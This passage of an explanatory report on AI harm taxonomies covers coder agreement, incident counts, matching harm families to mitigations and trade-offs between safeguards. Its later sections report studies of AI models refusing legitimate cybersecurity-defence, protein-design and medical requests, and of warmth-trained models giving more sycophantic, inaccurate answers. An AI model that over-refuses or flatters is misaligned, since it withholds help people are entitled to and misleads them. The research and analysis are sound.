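The low kappa in the second row reflects a real problem, although kappa can seem too low when one category dominates. The two people agree on 80 cases, all of them misuse. They never agree on a case of misinformation, so nobody could rely on them to find one. AC1 gives a better idea of their consistency across all the cases, so both measures are useful.

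Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, reported both for a study of Reddit posts. They used a language model to sort 575,000 posts about AI harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, giving each post every label that applied. Two researchers then judged whether all, some or none of the labels on each of 60 posts were correct.

The researchers agreed on 43 of the 60 posts (71.7%). Kappa was 0.31 and AC1 was 0.645. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) lists the usual labels for a version of kappa, by which 0.31 is "fair" and 0.645 would be "substantial". The two scores differ because one answer was much more common than the others. They imply chance agreement of about 59% for kappa and about 20% for AC1.

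Rowe and colleagues attribute the modest agreement to vague posts and the fluid boundaries between harms. Their test may have been easier than ordinary sorting, since the researchers judged only labels the model had already chosen. Two people each choosing from all 59 labels might well have agreed less often.

### Why some studies find higher agreement

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of news from 27 countries, reported almost perfect agreement among people sorting cases. Agreement was lower in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children. Both studies used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0.97 means that people disagreed 3% as much as they would have by chance.

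| Study | What two people sorted | Labels allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | 1,060 short summaries of single impacts | One | Alpha 0.97 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 incident reports | One harm to individuals, one harm to a wider population and one main cause | Alpha 0.73 for harms, 0.67 for causes |
| Rowe and colleagues | A model's labels for 60 Reddit posts | Several | Kappa 0.31, AC1 0.645 |

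Allaham and colleagues' material was much easier to sort because GPT-4o had already summarized each negative impact in the news articles separately. An article about the false accusation against Marsh might have produced one summary about her reputation and another about the patient's health. Separating the impacts this way would have removed much of the overlap before anyone chose a category.

The people who sorted the summaries had also helped create the categories. They started with 16 from an existing taxonomy, AIR 2024, added 16 of their own for impacts that didn't fit, and revised the definitions as they went. Their alpha shows that two colleagues can reach a shared understanding, but not that a stranger could apply the same categories from the written definitions.

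GPT-4o provides a rough test of that. Allaham and colleagues gave it the definitions and asked it to sort the same summaries. Its F1 score was 0.60, even after they merged the categories into broader groups. (F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, and 1 is perfect.) It put 155 of the 1,060 summaries (14.6%) in an irrelevant category. More often, it erred by choosing another plausible category. The model's limitations may explain some of these errors, but many seem to result from overlap.

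Jiao and colleagues are more cautious about their own results and treat their findings about causes as provisional. They follow Krippendorff's convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones. Agreement was lowest where the boundaries are disputed, for example between improper and malicious use. This fits the difference in criteria, because a news report may describe exactly what a chatbot wrote without establishing what the user intended.

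When coders may record only one harm to an individual, they also need rules for choosing it. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, a detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers recorded a loss of rights and freedom rather than a physical harm, because the student had no bodily injury. Another team could just as reasonably have recorded the fear the student must have felt.

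### People tend to choose one label

Detailed instructions don't remove the difficulty. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on AI security at Cisco, wrote a long rulebook for each of several harms. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines. Four people used the rulebooks to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of tests for harmful behaviour, deciding separately whether each category applied.

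In practice, annotators often treated the categories as alternatives. For instance, after filing a conversation under financial harm, they would not also mark it as nonviolent crime, although the rulebook for nonviolent crime covered it. Berlin and Swanda found this pattern when they examined 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most of the language models tested. Annotators also reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules.

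The effect of these habits depends on the category. The table shows how often three readers of the same rulebook did not all agree on whether a user intended harm.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three language models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

Nonviolent crime ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, so it has many uncertain boundaries. Hate speech has a narrower definition, but its low figure may also reflect how few of the conversations contained any. HarmBench has no hate speech category, and people can easily agree that a request for a computer virus isn't hate speech. These figures aren't corrected for chance.

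The language models were more consistent partly because they judged each category separately, needing only that category's rules. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

Berlin and Swanda also label intent and content separately, so no one has to choose between misuse and the families defined by content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. The reverse happens when a user innocently asks for a summary of an online discussion and the summary repeats abuse from it. The same approach would suit the seven families, with a separate yes or no for each, though it would not make hidden intentions easier to discover.

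Some classification systems require a single label for each case. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to sort reports of AI incidents, assigns each incident to one of seven broad domains. The domains come from *The AI risk repository*, whose team had not tested whether outsiders could apply its categories. In the pilot study of June 2026, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, so each incident accounts for ten percentage points of their agreement on domains.

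The reviewers also rated how severe each incident was for ten types of harm. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31, compared with 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. After the researchers revised its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five of the tracker's classifications. But the researchers had used the same ten incidents to revise the instructions, and a kappa of 0.31 isn't hard to match. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans a larger study and suggests scoring each incident's relevance to all seven domains.

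### How incident databases count overlapping harms

A database that allows only one label per incident leaves some harms uncounted. Suppose 100 chatbot answers contain false accusations, and 30 of them also copy a newspaper article. If coders always choose misinformation, the database will show 100 misinformation cases and no copyright cases. If they can choose both labels, it will show 100 and 30, but adding the two figures would give 130 cases instead of 100.

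The MIT tracker uses both methods. It assigns each incident to a single domain and now also rates its severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 types of harm, so one incident can count under several types. According to the AI Incident Database, which supplies the tracker's reports, the severity scale was needed because the domains describe types of risk and have no specific category for harms such as death or financial loss. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also records several harms for one event. Its incident monitor lists a fake image as both a violation of rights, because it damaged someone's reputation, and a harm to communities, because it misinformed them.

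A category's share can depend heavily on whether one counts harm codes or incidents. Li and colleagues' 499 incidents have 802 harm codes, about 1.6 each. The largest category, autonomy, has 178 codes, which is 22% of all codes but could represent as many as 36% of the incidents.

Autonomy ranks first partly because Li and colleagues include both impersonation or identity theft (108 codes) and the loss of intellectual property or rights over one's own likeness (69 codes). Without those 69, autonomy would have 109 codes, barely more than the 106 for political and economic harms. Which harm counts as the most common may therefore depend as much on how the categories are defined as on the incidents.

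Misuse is the most commonly reported cause of harm in the largest collections. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to *How is AI harming us?*, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the underlying database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. In the tracker, malicious actors account for more incidents than any other domain, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. About half of the incidents were intentional. In Li and colleagues' smaller collection, malicious use was a cause of 198 incidents, or 40%.

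Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the tracker's reports, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how often language models cause each kind of harm.

### What the counts miss

Reporting to the AI Incident Database is voluntary, and people are unlikely to report a private conversation that leaves someone lonelier. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* states that its scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. In an earlier version of the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, no year had more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents. Li and colleagues recorded one case of job loss.

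Other sources give a very different picture of which harms are common.

| Study | Material | Most common category | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499 incidents | Autonomy, 178 of 802 harm codes | 2 harm codes |
| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 news articles that mention negative impacts | Societal risks, 50.6% of articles | 1.9% of articles |
| Rowe and colleagues | 575,000 Reddit posts | User frustration, 45% of posts | Too rare for its own category |

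About a quarter of the news articles discuss economic risks. That count can include an article warning that AI may replace translators, which an incident database could not record because it describes no particular event. The figure also reflects what journalists choose to cover, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all harm is economic.

Reddit posts reveal more about everyday problems. Frustration was the most common category, followed by inaccurate answers (16%) and psychological distress (14%). More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and many complaints were about routine product faults. In a check of 50 posts that the model had selected as describing AI harm, only 70% did.

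Even so, the posts described a harm that Rowe and colleagues did not find in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion or a change in its personality. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. By the criteria of the seven families, this grief is a human-computer interaction harm. It can occur without a false answer, a malicious user or a broken law, and the people affected may never think to report it as an incident.

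## How does a harm's family help in choosing a mitigation?

A harm's family can help people choose a mitigation if the harms in it have similar causes. For example, many information hazards, such as leaked phone numbers, arise because a model memorised its training data. The developer chose that data and so can remove the numbers from it.

Harms in a family share a mechanism, and that mechanism has a point of origin, the stage at which the risk first arises. The point of origin suggests where to act and who can do so. Each step of this argument is in the 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues.

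### Six points of origin

The report names six points of origin and links each to one or more of its risk areas.

| Point of origin | Areas affected | Remedies or decisions it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Discrimination; information hazards | Curate and document the data, fine-tune the model, filter its output |
| Robustness of the model | Information hazards | Use training methods such as differential privacy |
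| Formal structure and training process | Misinformation | None under this heading |
| Computing cost | Environmental harms | Choose the data, model size and training method with energy use in mind |
| Intentional use | Malicious use; economic harms | Restrict access, regulate, and question uses that would do harm even if the model were accurate |
| Accessibility of applications | Discrimination; unequal access | Consider which languages the model serves and who can afford it |

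The families and the points of origin don't match one to one. Information hazards appear under two points of origin, and economic and environmental harms appear under three. Human-computer interaction harms appear under none, although the report's summary attributes them partly to training objectives and product design. A harm's family therefore narrows the search for a mitigation, but often leaves several possible origins to consider.

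A team also has to find out where the harm originated in its own case. A hiring tool that scores women lower may have learned this from web text, from the people who rated its answers or from the employer's past decisions. The report notes that models are opaque even to experts, and recommends research on tracing an output back to its source in the model.

### How much work the grouping saves

Weidinger and colleagues list seven kinds of mitigation. Governments can regulate, and affected communities can help build better datasets. Technical researchers can make models more robust, while researchers in ethics and language can write better tests and fine-tuning data. The other three kinds are operational decisions (such as releasing a model to only a few users), research management (such as moving effort to a neglected problem) and product design (such as choosing an assistant's voice).

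A team that considered every kind of mitigation for each of the report's 21 risks would have 147 pairs to assess. If it considered them for each of the seven families instead, it would have 49:

21 × 7 = 147, and 7 × 7 = 49

The team would still have to place each risk in a family. The 21 risks come from only six areas, so adding intellectual property risks would lengthen the full list and increase the saving.

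Real lists of mitigations are much longer. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Comparing each one with 21 risks would take 17,451 judgements, and with seven families 5,817. Nobody is likely to do either in full, so teams need a way to decide where to look first.

### Where each family responds

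The table below rates seven places where someone can intervene. "Data" includes a model's training text and the documents it looks up when it answers. "Strong" means a measure there acts on the cause of the family's typical case. "Partial" means it reaches only some cases or is easy to get around, and "none" means it has little or no effect. The ratings are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them.

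| Family | Data | Training | Output filter | Access | Interface | Contract | Public policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and hate speech | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| Information hazards | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Misinformation | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
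| Misuse | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | Partial |
| Human-computer interaction | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | None | Partial |
| Socioeconomic | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | Strong |
| Intellectual property and legal | Strong | Partial | Partial | None | None | Strong | Strong |

Based on these ratings, 10 combinations of harm family and mitigation are promising, and a team can rule out 11. The other 28 are rated partial, and a team would need to know more about its product to choose among them.

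The next table gives the reason for each family's strong ratings and one harm in that family that the strongly rated measures would do little to prevent.

| Family | Why the strongest measures work | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and hate speech | More text in a language improves the answers in it | A hiring tool that prefers men |
| Information hazards | A model can't memorise a phone number it never saw | An illness inferred from other people's writing |
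| Misinformation | A document can supply a fact the model lacks | A miscount of the letters in the user's own question |
| Misuse | Checking who users are reveals more than their requests do | Fraud that needs only well-written emails |
| Human-computer interaction | Training rewards and product design cause flattery and a human-like manner | Loneliness when a useful answer replaces a talk with a colleague |
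| Socioeconomic | Governments can charge for emissions | A translator's lost income, which needs a different policy |
| Intellectual property and legal | A licence pays authors for the copying | A new thriller in a novelist's style |

Four families have a strong rating for data, but the work differs: adding Javanese text for one, deleting phone numbers for another, keeping reference documents up to date for misinformation, and paying for novels or leaving them out for intellectual property. Advice to "fix the data" is therefore too vague to be useful unless it names the family, and often the particular risk as well.

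### A medical chatbot with $100,000

Suppose a company building a medical-advice chatbot has $100,000 to spend on safety. Its team goes through the families, thinks of five measures, and estimates what each would cost and how many serious harms it would prevent in a year. The figures in this example are invented, and no two measures prevent the same harm.

| Measure | Family | Cost | Harms prevented |
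|---|---|---|---|
| Look up current clinical guidelines before answering | Misinformation | $60,000 | 20 |
| Tell users with warning signs to see a doctor | Human-computer interaction | $20,000 | 12 |
| Remove names from patient records used in training | Information hazards | $20,000 | 5 |
| Test and improve answers in Spanish | Discrimination | $40,000 | 10 |
| Check users' identity | Misuse | $40,000 | 1 |

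The best use of the budget is to look up guidelines, send people with warning signs to a doctor and remove names from the records. Together they cost $100,000 and prevent 37 harms. A team that thought only about accuracy might have bought the guideline system and spent the other $40,000 on having doctors check a sample of answers. If those checks prevented eight more harms, the team would have prevented 28 in total.

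The families helped the team think of measures it might have missed, but the team ranked the measures using estimates of cost and effect, which a taxonomy doesn't supply. If telling users to see a doctor prevented only four harms instead of 12, spending the money on guidelines and Spanish would be better, because it would prevent 30 harms instead of 29.

The choice of mitigation is also limited by the product. Weidinger and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers could make a model return a blank response on sensitive subjects such as medicine. That may suit a general chatbot, but it would stop a medical one from doing its job. In their 2021 report, they wrote that riskier uses need stricter standards, which a language model may be unable to meet in some cases. The company might then do best not to launch the chatbot.

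### When the shortcut fails

Choosing by family works well when measures differ in effect more between families than within them. Let e(m, r) be the number of harms from risk r that measure m prevents. If a company picks one measure for a whole family instead of the best one for each risk, it gives up

loss = Σᵣ maxₘ e(m, r) − maxₘ Σᵣ e(m, r)

The loss is zero whenever the same measure is best for every risk in the family.

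Suppose a model causes 100 harmful leaks and 100 harmful inferences a year, both of which are information hazards. The company can clean the training data or train the model to decline personal questions. The table compares two invented sets of effects.

| | Cleaning: leaks / inferences prevented | Declining: leaks / inferences prevented | One measure for the family | Best measure for each risk |
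|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar effects within the family | 80 / 70 | 30 / 40 | 150 | 150 |
| Different effects within the family | 80 / 5 | 30 / 60 | 90 | 140 |

The company loses nothing by choosing one measure for the whole family when the effects are similar, but when they differ, it prevents 50 fewer harms than if it paid for both measures. The second row is closer to reality, because cleaning does little to stop inference.

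The setting of an error can matter more than its type. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios based on real incidents. In one, a chatbot says that no African country begins with K, which spoils a trivia question. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts for a guest with a nut allergy. The researchers classed both as failures of common sense, and both count as misinformation. For the trivia question, participants mostly mentioned wasted time, false beliefs and loss of trust. For the recipe, they mentioned bodily injury. A general warning about errors might be enough for the trivia question, but the recipe needs a check against a list of allergens.

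Some measures fail the condition in the opposite way, because they help with every family about equally. Of the mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected, only 12% are technical and security measures, while about 30% concern governance and oversight, such as protecting whistleblowers or making a board responsible for safety. Knowing a harm's family barely helps a company decide whether to protect whistleblowers. The researchers tried grouping the mitigations by the risk each one addresses, but more mitigations fitted a scheme based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure targets technology or human behaviour.

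Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that a risk's point of origin is "not a direct guide" to an effective mitigation. Several measures may work, and one applied later can be more practical than one applied at the source. A developer that can't rewrite the web, for instance, can still filter its model's output about ethnic groups.

They also recommend using several measures at once. If cleaning removes 80% of the phone numbers that a model would otherwise leak, and an output filter catches 80% of the rest, only 4% get through. But if both rely on the same list of phone number formats, the filter will miss most of the numbers that cleaning missed, and close to 20% could get through.

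### Refusals and classifiers by category

Developers can use categories to decide how a model should respond to a risky question. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a public test for this, built from five of DeepMind's six areas. The test leaves out automation, access and environmental harms. The paper's stated reason is that it studied text-only models that couldn't use other software, but a better reason may be that such harms don't show in a model's replies.

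The researchers divided the five areas into 12 types of harm and about 60 specific risks, then used GPT-4 to help write 939 questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. They counted three responses as safe: declining, disputing the question's assumption, and giving general advice with suitable warnings. These suit different harms. For example, a model can decline to reveal someone's address, dispute a claim that an ethnic group is lazy, and give cautious general advice about a medicine.

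In 5,634 replies from six models, the commercial models varied their style by type of harm. GPT-4's replies averaged 12 words when it was asked to help with illegal activities and 108 when it was asked for medical, legal or financial advice. Claude's averaged 16 and 288. The open model LLaMA-2 varied much less, averaging 144 and 194, but it was the best of the six at not following risky instructions, so how much a model varies its style of refusal is not a reliable measure of its safety.

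The reply lengths also give a rough check on whether families are the right level of detail. GPT-4's average reply length was similar for the two types of misinformation (117 and 108 words) but varied more across the three types of misuse (12, 60 and 64 words). Across all 12 types, the family accounts for about 61% of the variance in GPT-4's average length, while five random groups of the same sizes would account for about 36%. Knowing the family therefore helps somewhat in predicting reply length, although length is a crude measure of how a model responds.

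A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the test, because the researchers included only questions that a model may safely refuse. The company with the medical chatbot would also need a set of harmless questions, to find out how many patients its safeguards turn away.

Wang and colleagues also trained small classifiers, with fewer than 600 million parameters, to judge whether a reply was harmful. Overall, the classifiers did about as well as GPT-4, so a developer could check many replies with little compute. The models in this study are old, but the approach is still relevant because a developer who uses a separate classifier for each category can set a different threshold for each.

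Suppose that letting a harmful reply through does damage h, and wrongly blocking a harmless one does damage w. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the developer should block a reply when the probability p that it is harmful satisfies

p > w / (w + h)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for help with a school essay, the threshold is 50%. If the harmful reply is 999 times worse, as it might be for help with a weapon, the threshold is 0.1%. Cheating and weapons both belong to the misuse family, so a single threshold for misuse would be far too strict for essays or far too lax for weapons.

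### Responses to real incidents

Records of past incidents show what people did about a harm. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to find the responses described in news articles about 9,705 incident entries from three databases. The model found and classified responses for 6,893 of the entries. The researchers started with the 23 types of mitigation that Saeri and colleagues had defined, but needed nine more, including court action, compensation and denial.

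Investigating the incident was the most common response. Action by courts, police or regulators appeared in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database, and a restriction on the system or its use appeared in 20% to 25%. News coverage probably inflates the legal share, since lawsuits are public and changes to a model usually aren't.

Popchanovska and colleagues don't divide the responses by family in their main results, but they traced individual cases, four of which involved false statements made without intent to deceive.

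| False output | Reported response |
|---|---|
| Lawyers in New York cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up | A judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 |
| ChatGPT said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons | A digital rights group complained to the data protection authority; ChatGPT began to search current news articles |
| The news site CNET published AI-written articles containing errors | CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories, and its owner paused the articles |
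| Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy | A tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812 |

Looking up reliable documents, a mitigation for the misinformation family, might have helped in all four cases. But different people acted each time, and knowing the family would not have been enough to predict who, because that depended on who had relied on the false statement and who had a duty to check it.

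The study records what news articles reported, including promises that companies may not have kept. It doesn't show whether any response reduced harm, and Popchanovska and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### The risks that developers list

A taxonomy can also serve as a checklist, and there is good evidence that developers would benefit from one. A model card is a document that describes a model's uses and limitations. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had a section on risks, and 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had a risk section with real information.

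The researchers sorted the risks on those cards and 869 incidents into an extended version of DeepMind's taxonomy. Misuse made up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, but more than 22% of the incidents. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the mentions and 27% of the incidents. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a card describes one model and an incident has to attract press attention. Even so, a developer who had gone through the families one by one would have been less likely to forget misuse.

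Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry in a list of risks at least describe the situation in which the harm might occur. They considered one developer's entry for a video model, "outputs realistic faces", too vague to help with mitigation. The faces might appear in a film, a romance scam or a fake political endorsement.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft as writing that different risk profiles may "inform different mitigation strategies". But the assessment found no evidence that the company had a risk model, meaning an account of the causal pathways to harm, for any of its risk areas. Without such an account, a company can name a risk area but can't use the mechanism of harm to choose a mitigation.

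### Who should act

Where a measure applies usually determines who can carry it out. A developer controls the training data, the company that sells a chatbot controls its interface, and a legislature controls the law. The developer and the seller may be the same company.

In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues place much of the responsibility for mitigation on developers. Few other organisations have the skills, computing power and access needed to study an unreleased model. Developers often build the applications too, and models can move from research into products so quickly that outsiders have little time to prepare. A single company can also fix some problems alone, such as an assistant that presents itself as a submissive woman. Misinformation usually needs a wider response because its effects depend partly on how well public debate can withstand false claims, so Weidinger and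 colleagues also call for governments and civil society to act.

Public opinion is similar. In the 2026 survey by Li and colleagues, which let participants name more than one group, 48.9% named governments or regulators as responsible for dealing with the harms of generative AI, and 46.7% named AI companies. Only 11.6% named users, while 29.5% wanted a joint effort. The sample was not representative, as 93% already used generative AI, and the answers don't show who would be most effective. But they suggest that a company would find little support for leaving safety to its customers.

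### Does using a taxonomy lead to better choices?

None of these studies tests whether people choose better mitigations when they use a taxonomy. Rao and colleagues show that developers overlook risks, and Wang and colleagues show that categories can organise a safety test. Saeri and colleagues call matching mitigations to risks "a critical next step". They did not assess how well the mitigations work or what they cost, but they found that many don't specify a risk, which makes them harder to choose and evaluate.

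Other taxonomies are also presented as guides to mitigation. A summary in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) describes a scheme that sorts risks by the part of the system involved. According to the summary, this helps readers find the relevant part and "choose appropriate mitigation strategies", but the summary reports no test of that claim.

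An experiment could help settle whether the families improve teams' choice of mitigations. Researchers could give 60 teams the same product and budget, and ask each team to choose its mitigations. Twenty teams would get a list of risks sorted into the seven families, 20 would get the same list unsorted, and 20 would get no list. The researchers would then apply each team's choices to the product and measure the harmful behaviour that remained. If the teams with the sorted list did no better than those with the unsorted one, any benefit from the families would come from being reminded of the risks, not from the grouping.

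## When does reducing one harm increase another?

Reducing one harm can increase another when a safeguard changes more than its designers intended. A filter that blocks insults to Muslims may also block a Muslim's question about fasting. A team that handles harms one at a time would see fewer insults and count the filter as a success, without measuring the harm that grew. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that measures against toxic speech can make a model work less well for some social groups.

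### Detoxification and minority dialects

Detoxification means changing a model, or how software samples from it, so that it produces less hateful or offensive text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four methods on GPT-2. One trained the model further on harmless text, two steered its word choice as it wrote, and the fourth generated ten replies and kept the least toxic.

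They measured the side effects with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the mainstream English of white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

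Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare the detoxified models' writing with ordinary GPT-2's. All four methods made the text less toxic, but quality suffered more when the opening words were in African American English. The models were especially likely to change the subject.

The cause was the data behind all four methods, a collection of online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Also, many abusive comments are about minorities, so a word like "Muslim" becomes correlated with toxicity. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the comments containing the word are toxic, compared with 10% of the rest. A classifier that relied on that word alone would rate any comment containing it as three times as likely to be toxic as one without it.

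In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues cited Welbl and colleagues, among others, as evidence that detoxification tools disproportionately misclassify writing by marginalised groups. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and developers rely much more on human feedback. But human feedback can introduce the same bias, since reward models often give African American English lower scores.

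### Privacy training and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much one person's records can change a trained model. This protects the person, but it also makes it hard for the model to learn anything found in only a few people's records. Under the guarantee, the records of k people can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^(kε).

Suppose ε is 0.1, a strong guarantee, and only five people in the training data use a certain dialect expression. Suppose also that without their records, there is a 1% chance that training produces a model that understands the expression. With their records, the chance is at most 1% × e^0.5, or about 1.6%. If 100 people use the expression, the multiplier can be as high as e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer limits that chance.

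The noise that developers add during training has a similar effect. In a simplified example, each person's data can shift the model's parameters by at most one unit, and the noise is typically about 50 units. If 10,000 people's data shift the parameters in the same direction, the noise is 0.5% of the combined shift, compared with 50% for only 100 people. The cap on each person's shift can make this worse, because the examples a model handles badly tend to produce the largest shifts and so are reduced the most. Such examples often come from groups that are rare in the data.

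So the loss of accuracy tends to fall on the people the model already serves worst, and a measure against information hazards can add to discrimination. The formula doesn't show how large the loss would be in a real chatbot, which depends on ε, the size of the group and how closely its language resembles everyone else's.

A developer could compensate by collecting more text from small groups, but this would reduce their privacy. Weidinger and colleagues note that detecting and reducing stereotypes can require extra data about minorities, and they recommend involving the affected groups on fair terms.

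### Safeguards that refuse legitimate requests

Over-refusal means declining a request the model could safely have answered. It is a common side effect of safeguards against misuse, because legitimate users and criminals often need the same information.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them on average. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware. These figures count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals.

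The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Judging by the overall rate, only about one request in twenty contained such words, so these requests account for few of the refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, which is also above the overall rate. When the researchers removed those statements and kept the tasks the same, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to refuse more often after such claims because attackers make them too.

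Models differ widely in how often they refuse biology requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design requests to 19 models in May 2026. The requests came in sets of three, which described the same task for proteins of low, medium and high risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models.

A model can refuse often without being good at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, which is essentially the share of high-risk requests a model refuses minus the share of low-risk ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of high-risk requests and 85% of low-risk ones scores only 0.05, while one that refuses 60% of high-risk requests and 5% of low-risk ones scores 0.55. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better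 at detecting high-risk requests, which suggests that it mainly refused more low-risk ones.

These rates can change within months. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, refused nearly all of the company's questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxed the biology blocks in August. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but said its classifiers would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

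Refusals of medical questions seem to be rare. *HealMed* (2026) measured explicit refusals by four commercial models, using 400 answers per model in each of nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 0.44%, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. But 14 of GPT-4o's 16 refusals were in Swahili, where it refused 1.5% of questions, and Zulu, where it refused 2%, so even a very low average rate can hide a difference between groups.

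Chatbots have also avoided questions about minorities. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's Zo, which in 2018 could discuss Christianity but not Islam. More recent models may do better. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests about its usage policy, users' well-being, and bias, though it was testing its own models.

### Warmth and accuracy

A developer may have good reasons to make a chatbot warmer, for instance so that it doesn't state a serious diagnosis too bluntly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They compared each model with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

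The warm models made more errors, especially when the user was sad or mistaken:

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the table's average for plain questions is 7.4. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to seem kind, and that models learn the two habits together.

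Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the replies it is trained on, so the researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. This is good evidence that tone affects error rates, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

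Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations of the same type, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. For example, both lowered Llama's score on the test of common falsehoods by 9 points. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

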